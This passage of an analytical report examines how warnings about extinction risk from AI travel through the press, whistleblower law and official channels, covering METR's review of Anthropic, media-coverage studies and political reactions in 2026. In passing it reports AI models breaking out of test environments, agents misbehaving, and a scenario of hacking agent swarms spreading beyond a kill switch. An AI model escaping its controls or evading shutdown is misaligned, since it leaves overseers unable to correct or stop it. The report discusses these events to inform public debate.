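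Readers could not check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

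The argument about competitors is reasonable for anyone who fears a race, and it also suits the company's commercial interest. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a given deletion. A government inspector who could read the full text might settle the question without publishing it, but METR was at Anthropic by invitation and had no such official to support it.

METR's access led to one finding that a journalist could hardly have reached alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

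Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have provided access and free use of their models. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the November report, who declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that a researcher in that position must withdraw. It said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, but it had acknowledged in May that some had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Cotra, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board.

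METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public more than once. METR (2026) reviewed another of the company's risk reports in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected partly to a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. This is good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it is shown, but a company can still stop inviting an evaluator whose conclusions it dislikes.

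The report came out two days after the midterm elections, which Mother Jones says dominated the news. Outlets in Utah, Britain and India carried the Associated Press story about it, but nothing suggests that it reached an audience like Coxon's. OpenAI's more modest findings about its own models suggest that METR's result may not apply to the whole industry.

METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the company agrees, what happens next will depend on its own rules.

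### What the law protects

METR's researchers had permission to see the data and to publish their conclusions. An employee who discloses the same information without permission may lose their job or be sued, and the law protects only some disclosures to certain people.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter demanding a "right to warn". LawAI, a legal research group, notes that they considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. California and the EU have since closed part of that gap.

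| Law | What a person can report | To whom | The press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rules | possible violations of securities law | the SEC | no protection |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | the state attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | not included |
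| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | breaches of the AI Act | the employer, national authorities, EU bodies such as the AI Office | protection on conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of law, and serious dangers to the public | regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the employer | not included |

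Of the laws in force, only SB 53 explicitly protects a warning about a catastrophic AI risk even if the company has broken no rule. Its threshold for "catastrophic" is far below mass death or social collapse. The term covers a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally and send them monthly updates on their report.

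SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, would probably qualify. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have qualified even if he had gone to the attorney general instead of posting on X. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal.

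The EU directive protects more people, including contractors, shareholders and former employees, but they must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law. Careless work on extreme risks can break the law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025 that people can use anonymously and in any official EU language. Protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act did not begin until 2 August 2026.

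The directive is also the only law in the table that can protect someone who goes to the press. A person must usually report to an authority first and may go public if it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can skip that step if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip it if an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or if reporting to one would expose her to retaliation. An AI employee could argue strongly that losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible, but she would still need a suspected breach, and Coxon didn't allege one in the thread.

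American employees take a greater risk when they talk to journalists than when they talk to officials. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had been fired after speaking to a newspaper. It held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, did not cover disclosures to the media. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who reports a suspected violation of the law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but has no similar provision for telling a reporter.

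Senator Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would make restrictive agreements unenforceable against protected reports, let whistleblowers take their cases to federal court, and offer them double back pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists more than a dozen organisations that support the bill, including the Government Accountability Project and Encode AI. AIWI, in a case study that cites material from January 2026, describes the bill as still moving through Congress.

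In the meantime, many American employees depend on their companies' own promises. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for January 2026 gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

### Figures on use and results

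Too little information is public to say how often AI staff use these channels. California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals, but only from January 2027. It is unclear how many reports the AI Office's tool has received, and by November 2026 people using it had been protected from retaliation for only three months. The SEC's published totals cover all industries and don't show how many complaints came from AI companies. An answer to Grassley's 2024 question to OpenAI would have provided a useful figure for one company.

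The clearest results so far are legislative. AIWI credits the dispute over OpenAI's contracts with influencing SB 53 and Grassley's bill. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, testified to the Senate about whistleblower protection in September 2024. But the dispute began with Kokotajlo's online comment and Piper's article, so the official channels don't account for all of that influence. None of the three warnings is publicly known to have led an authority to fine an AI company, inspect its models or delay a release. Such an action could remain confidential for a time, and METR's report was only days old when the first reactions appeared.

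## What the cases share, and what studies of coverage and audiences show

Unlike the complaint to the SEC, Hinton's briefing and METR's report, the eight warnings below went straight to the public.

| Warning | Original claim | What retellings lost | Who became the story | Label | Did a correction travel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | people might misuse the model, so OpenAI would withhold it as an experiment | "may be", and OpenAI's doubts about its decision | OpenAI | hype | none known; a headline in November repeated the exaggeration |
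| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | half of 162 researchers gave at least 10% to loss of control ending in extinction or permanent disempowerment | "or disempowerment", and how few people had answered | at first nobody, later the survey's funders | none | no; a campaigner made the same cut in late 2026 |
| Hinton leaves Google, 2023 | AI might become more intelligent than people and take control | "partly", in "partly regrets", and his main fear | Hinton | "godfather" | partly; several outlets carried his tweet |
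| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | the risk of extinction deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | very little | the company chiefs who signed | "doomerism", used as a decoy | none known |
| AI 2027, 2025–26 | 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but the authors' medians were later | the medians, and the ending in which people survive | Kokotajlo | "doomer", "doomsayer" | no; one publication replied and denied any error |
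| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | the model could outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic's plan to release similar models with safeguards | Anthropic and its rivalry with OpenAI | "fear-based marketing" | none known |
| Coxon, 2026 | people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | very little, though a presenter gave him Hubinger's number | Coxon | "whistleblower", or marketing | no; nobody corrected the presenter on air |
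| Hubinger, 2026 | a risk above 10% within ten years, but a low risk from present models | the low risk from present models | Hubinger, though less than Coxon | fear marketing | a few outlets quoted his follow-up |

Reporters or campaigners dropped a condition, definition or qualification in six of the eight cases. The other two, the 2023 statement and Coxon's post, contained almost nothing to cut because their writers had already left such details out. The title of AI 2027 also made it easier to drop qualifications, as did, apparently, Hubinger's decision to put his reassurance in a separate post. So in half of the cases, journalists were not solely responsible for what readers missed.

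Condensing a warning can also make it sound milder, as it did when the Associated Press reported Coxon's post and when Fortune compared Hubinger's estimate with the AI Impacts survey.

Coverage focused on individuals when there was a named person to write about. The survey's respondents were anonymous, so critics looked at who had paid for it. Anonymity may also have helped keep coverage of the SEC complaint focused on OpenAI's contracts, although another possible reason is that contracts are much easier to describe than a superintelligence.

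Critics called the warnings marketing or hype in five cases, more often than they used "doomer" or its variants. All five cases involved an AI company, its executives or someone who had just left such a company, so critics could easily suggest a commercial motive.

Hinton's correction was probably widely reported because he was famous and only he could say why he had left Google. The AI Futures Project had to explain the difference between a mode and a median, and hardly any outlets printed the explanation.

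These eight cases can't show how often the press distorts a warning, because all of them attracted unusual attention. An article that quoted a researcher accurately and was soon forgotten would not appear in the table. Finding out whether the cases are typical requires larger samples of news coverage.

### How common extinction is in AI news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language articles published by news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that mentioned a harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. An article could count in several categories.

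| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | lost jobs, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
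| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

The existential category includes loss of control that leads to war, so the share of articles about literal extinction must be smaller. The percentages also leave out articles that mentioned no harm. The existential category makes up about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles whose text the team obtained.

These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's sorting against 1,060 harms that two of them had sorted by hand, and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls.

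Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of their articles against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found a similar difference in the United States. In its category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about shortcomings such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails". The category appeared in 20% of the American articles, a figure that includes articles about such shortcomings as well as those about extinction.

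Until October 2024, then, extinction was a minor theme even in articles about AI's harms. The eight cases are therefore not typical of AI news. A count of themes can't show whether they are typical of news about extinction. Both samples end before AI 2027, the Mythos announcement and Coxon's resignation, so the proportions may have changed.

### Tone and sources after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news articles from the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with articles from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, leaving out sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. They used a program to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning,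 a statement or a risk.

The number of articles rose more than sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, although media attention "rose tenfold" according to the paper's abstract. The share of articles that mentioned danger increased from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings tripled as a share of everything the program labelled, and their number rose from 37 to 845, so someone reading the news at random was far more likely to come across one.

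Two of the researchers' annotators also read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other gave 31% and 67.5%. Many of the remaining sentences were neutral or described AI helping against a danger. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

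Coverage of superintelligence doesn't seem to explain the darker tone, since about 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence in each period. The number of such articles did rise, from 15 to 100. Ryazanov and colleagues also did not establish that ChatGPT caused the change. Their second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement. Some of the new warnings must have come from researchers who were campaigning to be heard.

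Before ChatGPT, most studies found that coverage of AI was positive. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024) describes several of them, including a 2018 analysis of British news by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues. Nearly 60% of the articles in that analysis were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In Canada, another team found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics.

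A small group of people also shapes the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of British and American news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, and only 6% of the experts were women. In another study they cite, one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles on AI in four outlets over 11 years. Metz also broke the news of Hinton's departure.

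This evidence partly supports Emily Bender's complaint that reporters favour industry insiders. It fits less well with the idea that journalists are obsessed with killer robots, at least before 2023. Both criticisms can be true of different articles, and a newspaper that prints a company's product claims without checking them may do the same with the fears of that company's employees.

### Where exaggeration starts

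None of these content analyses can show whether the articles were accurate. An article that quotes Hubinger in full and one that attributes his number to Coxon would each count as one mention of existential risk. Measuring accuracy requires comparing each article with the original claim.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, all issued in 2011. The researchers compared each release with the journal article behind it and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. Comparing each set took three to four hours. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim went further than the journal article's.

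| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, if the release did | News that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results from animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, there were about 4.3 exaggerated stories for every accurate one after an exaggerated press release, and about 0.2 after an accurate release. The odds of an exaggerated story were therefore 20 times higher when the release was exaggerated. They were 6.5 times higher for advice and 56 times higher for claims about people, though the last figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 15 to 211).

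Exaggerating brought the universities little or no extra coverage. Newspapers covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats didn't seem to discourage journalists. Newspapers covered 69% of the releases with a caveat about cause and 51% of those without one, but very few releases included a caveat.

The study by Sumner and colleagues was observational, so it could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Reporters might have overstated the same results without them. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the study received wide publicity. Exaggeration in the news also fell, but by too little to rule out chance, and the researchers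 warned that something other than the study's publicity might explain the improvement in the releases.

When someone warns about AI, a researcher's post or an AI company's announcement serves much the same purpose as a press release. If the health findings also apply to AI, researchers have more control over the headlines than they may think. GPT-2 is a counterexample, because OpenAI hedged its announcement and the Independent dropped the hedge within a day. Even in the health study, between 10% and 18% of stories exaggerated when the press release had not. Most AI warnings have no peer-reviewed article to serve as a baseline, so a similar study would have to compare the news with the researcher's full statement. That would measure distortion, but not whether the researcher was right.

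### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from the damage AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from pressing issues.

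Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants saw five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each was within ten years and how serious it would be.

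The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, about 6–7% of the scale's width.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference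 that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones, though they rated the two about equally serious.

This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence against what the House of Lords feared. A legislature has limited days for debate and a research funder has a limited budget, so time or money spent on extinction may leave less for other problems, even if every official worries about those too. Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions straight after one exposure, not how governments spend their time or how months of such stories affect readers.

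SciTechDaily published the University of Zurich's account of the study under the headline *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). A reader could take this to mean that the researchers had compared the actual risks, when they had asked members of the public for their opinions. Hoes and Gilardi also simplified when they wrote that one survey's median of 5% "is now referred to as 'p(doom)'", which implies that the term means only that figure.

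### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An editor may cut "between 5% and 20%" to "20%" to save space, but may also believe that readers distrust experts who sound unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that belief in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

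In the first experiment, some participants read, for example, that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

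Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. If trust follows a bell curve, then about 54 times out of 100, a random reader who saw no uncertainty would trust the number more than a random reader who saw the range. For the sentence, it would be about 65 times, and if there were no effect, 50. A range made almost no difference to trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence lowered it a little.

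The team added a range to the unemployment rate in a real article on the BBC website, giving it as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. It found that the ranges slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in its source.

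Van der Bles and colleagues also found that adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as less certain, so a headline writer who relies on that word has hardly hedged. People thought a number was about equally uncertain whether its range was half or twice the original width. Readers who see "5% to 20%" in a newspaper may therefore learn that an AI researcher is unsure, but not how unsure.

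These experiments tested figures about the past or present, and people may react differently to a p(doom), since they generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. Reactions to ranges also vary. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Still, the experiments give editors little reason to fear that printing a researcher's range will destroy her credibility. She may lose more credibility by saying in words that nobody knows, as Hinton did on Newsnight, although that is probably the most accurate thing to say about an AI catastrophe.

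### Advocacy and the "doomer" label

Hinton, Coxon and the signatories of the 2023 statement also said what they wanted done. Scientists often worry that doing so will make them look biased. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether it does in summer 2014 and published the results in 2017. Participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

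The study sampled 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. It fell only when he took a highly controversial position on building new nuclear power plants. In his commentary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned that the study should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

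An AI researcher who asks for more safety testing may be in the same position as Wilson when he urged people to act, while one who asks for a ban on superintelligence may be closer to Wilson when he spoke about nuclear power. This is a guess based on an experiment about climate change. Participants also read Wilson's own words, whereas most people learn of an AI warning from a headline that already includes the label.

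None of these experiments measured how the label "doomer" affects people's response to a speaker. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about extinction but asked them about AI, not about whether they trusted the person giving the warning. An experiment on the label would be simple to run. Participants would all read Hubinger's two posts, with the author described to a third of them as "an AI safety researcher", to a third as "an AI doomer" and to a third as "an AI whistleblower". The experimenters could then ask how much people trusted him, whether they wanted to read more, and whether they remembered that he thought the risk from present models was low. The label "doomer" might lower trust but make more people read on.

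Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, suggest another harm. From 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, they identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the central debates. They argue that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to familiar ways of framing the subject. A reader who knows only "doomers" and their opponents will misunderstand someone like Gary Marcus, who fears misinformation but not a robot takeover, whichever group they put him in.

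## Weighing reach against distortion when choosing a channel

Anyone deciding whether to take a warning to a journalist or an official needs to know what publicity achieves as well as what it distorts. The warnings of September 2026 are a good test because they drew more attention than any before them. Politicians and companies also had almost three months to respond before December.

### What followed the September warnings

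*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by 11 September, three days after Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Lichtenberg reported that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced talks with the leading AI laboratories, according to the Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

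Congress was slower to legislate. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, negotiators were debating whether to make AI companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters). The draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described legislation as largely stalled.

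Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to take up AI in January, but President Trump can veto what they pass and has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper said in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

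AI companies made some changes. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Mother Jones reported that the company also said it was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. But both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic released two in November, the same month it announced the delay.

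Dario Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation on 30 November. He raised the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay but doubted that the company would support a law based on it. He pointed out in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, the company's public promises are a poor measure of what publicity has achieved.

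Public opinion moved much less than the view counts might suggest. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll had 1,277 respondents and August's had about as many, so the three-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in general, but the September result alone can't show that.

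### How much the warnings caused

Some of the measures that reporters listed alongside the warnings were already under way. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, so the legislature must have passed it before Coxon resigned. Six US House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits in July. Senator John Thune told Reuters that same month he had been working on his bill "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

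Coxon and Hubinger may still have sped things up. Another version of the Reuters story, The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, said the accusations put pressure on Thune and his Democratic co-author, Amy Klobuchar. It also said the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by staff at the two companies, with comments from lawmakers who rarely join AI debates.

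The July attack on Hugging Face is the main rival explanation. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some evaluations over the summer after their models broke out of test environments. When OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, Reuters linked the decision to the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate's leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts "taken together" required a response.

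The attack made the warnings more believable, but it had not caused the same reaction by itself in July. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* calls Coxon's post the "tipping point" in public debate, which seems fair. Ted Cruz's reaction also suggests that the warning mattered mainly because of the attention it drew, since he had already heard an estimate at least as alarming as Hubinger's. He said on television that Elon Musk had told him on his podcast the year before that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

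Data centres are a better explanation for the election. The law firm Crowell & Moring's overview, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and those who did so because of noise and higher electricity bills may never have heard of Coxon.

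At most, the evidence supports the claim that the September posts determined how many politicians spoke up and when. The posts probably added to the pressure on companies and the Senate's negotiators. But the main bipartisan proposals came earlier, and nobody has shown that they would have fared differently without the posts.

Government action also followed the publicity of 2023. The day after the one-sentence statement on extinction was published, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the danger "very carefully". A week later he announced an international AI safety summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park in November. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at about the same time. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight.

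Supporters of going public can point to that sequence, but Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street six days before the statement appeared. In April, before Hinton left Google, the government had also promised £100 million for the task force that later became the institute. The chief executives' private access to Sunak may have mattered as much as their public signatures. In the United States the results didn't last, because Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office.

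### The case for going public

Wealthy donors to AI safety spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped put people who worried about AI into laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Yet the public still ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety. That ranking gives legislators little reason to spend time on the risk.

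Jeffrey Ladish left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. He later decided there was plenty of research but too few people explaining it to the public. Andrea Miotti, who founded the British non-profit ControlAI, likewise speaks of a "massive awareness gap".

Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different problem with working quietly. He told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk becoming "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt the companies. A researcher who depends on a company for access has a reason to soften her conclusions, and others are more likely to catch this if her conclusions are public.

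The best argument for going public is that people have a claim to the information whether or not it changes any law. Amodei wrote on 30 November that society deserves to see Anthropic's thinking, actions and policy recommendations. If a company's senior researchers think its future products might kill everyone, the people who would die have at least as strong a claim to know as its investors do. But this argument applies to the warning the researcher actually gave, and someone who reads "20%" without the "if" has received different information.

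ControlAI has tried to reach people who don't follow AI news. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. One of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

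These figures show that ControlAI can reach a large audience by paying people who already have one, but not what viewers understood or whether any of them contacted a politician. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, although he took the opposing views seriously. His audience therefore got a sponsored warning from a presenter who did not fully believe it. That may be better for viewers than hearing only from people who are convinced, but the payment gives critics an obvious reason to distrust the message.

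### The case for official channels first

An official can ask a follow-up question and insist on an answer. At a New York City Council hearing in October, Speaker Julie Menin asked AI executives to put a number on their worst-case risk. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, answered "I don't know," but told the hearing that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable.

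The second advantage is confidentiality. A regulator can read commercial secrets, or an account of how a model escaped its controls, without revealing them to competitors or attackers, and such details cannot be taken back once they are published.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money going into opposing AI camps had divided the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as a cause to support or resist. She thinks this weakens policy and draws attention from civil rights. Hickok was criticising the campaigns as a whole and did not say that individuals should go to regulators first, but her argument supports researchers who want to speak to officials before becoming associated with either camp.

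Singal, who supports effective altruism and knows people in AI safety, describes another benefit of staying out of the news. He objects to what he calls the "Weirdo Argument", in which people dismiss warnings because many of those who give them belong to unusual subcultures. An official reading a technical complaint has less reason to care whether its writer belongs to one.

Official channels can also fail without drawing attention. The SEC has disclosed no action on the OpenAI complaint, and the senators with the most influence over AI bills missed Hinton's briefing. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public after an authority fails to act.

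### Using both

The OpenAI whistleblowers went to the SEC and Congress before their complaint reached the newspapers, so reporters had something specific to describe. Ladish's career suggests that a whole field could follow a similar order, producing research for policymakers first and explaining it to the public once there is something solid to explain.

Coxon, by contrast, went from X to national television and then to the New York hearing. His fame probably helped him get a seat there, but by then politicians were using his warning to support their own remedies. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for his bill requiring a kill switch in AI systems. On *Meet the Press*, Coxon said that such a switch would probably work on many systems for now, but might soon fail if a swarm of AI agents had spread by hacking across the internet, according to Mint's *‘They want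 to slow down’*. He wanted Congress to let the laboratories regulate themselves while it worked out longer-term rules, which few of the politicians quoting him would have chosen.

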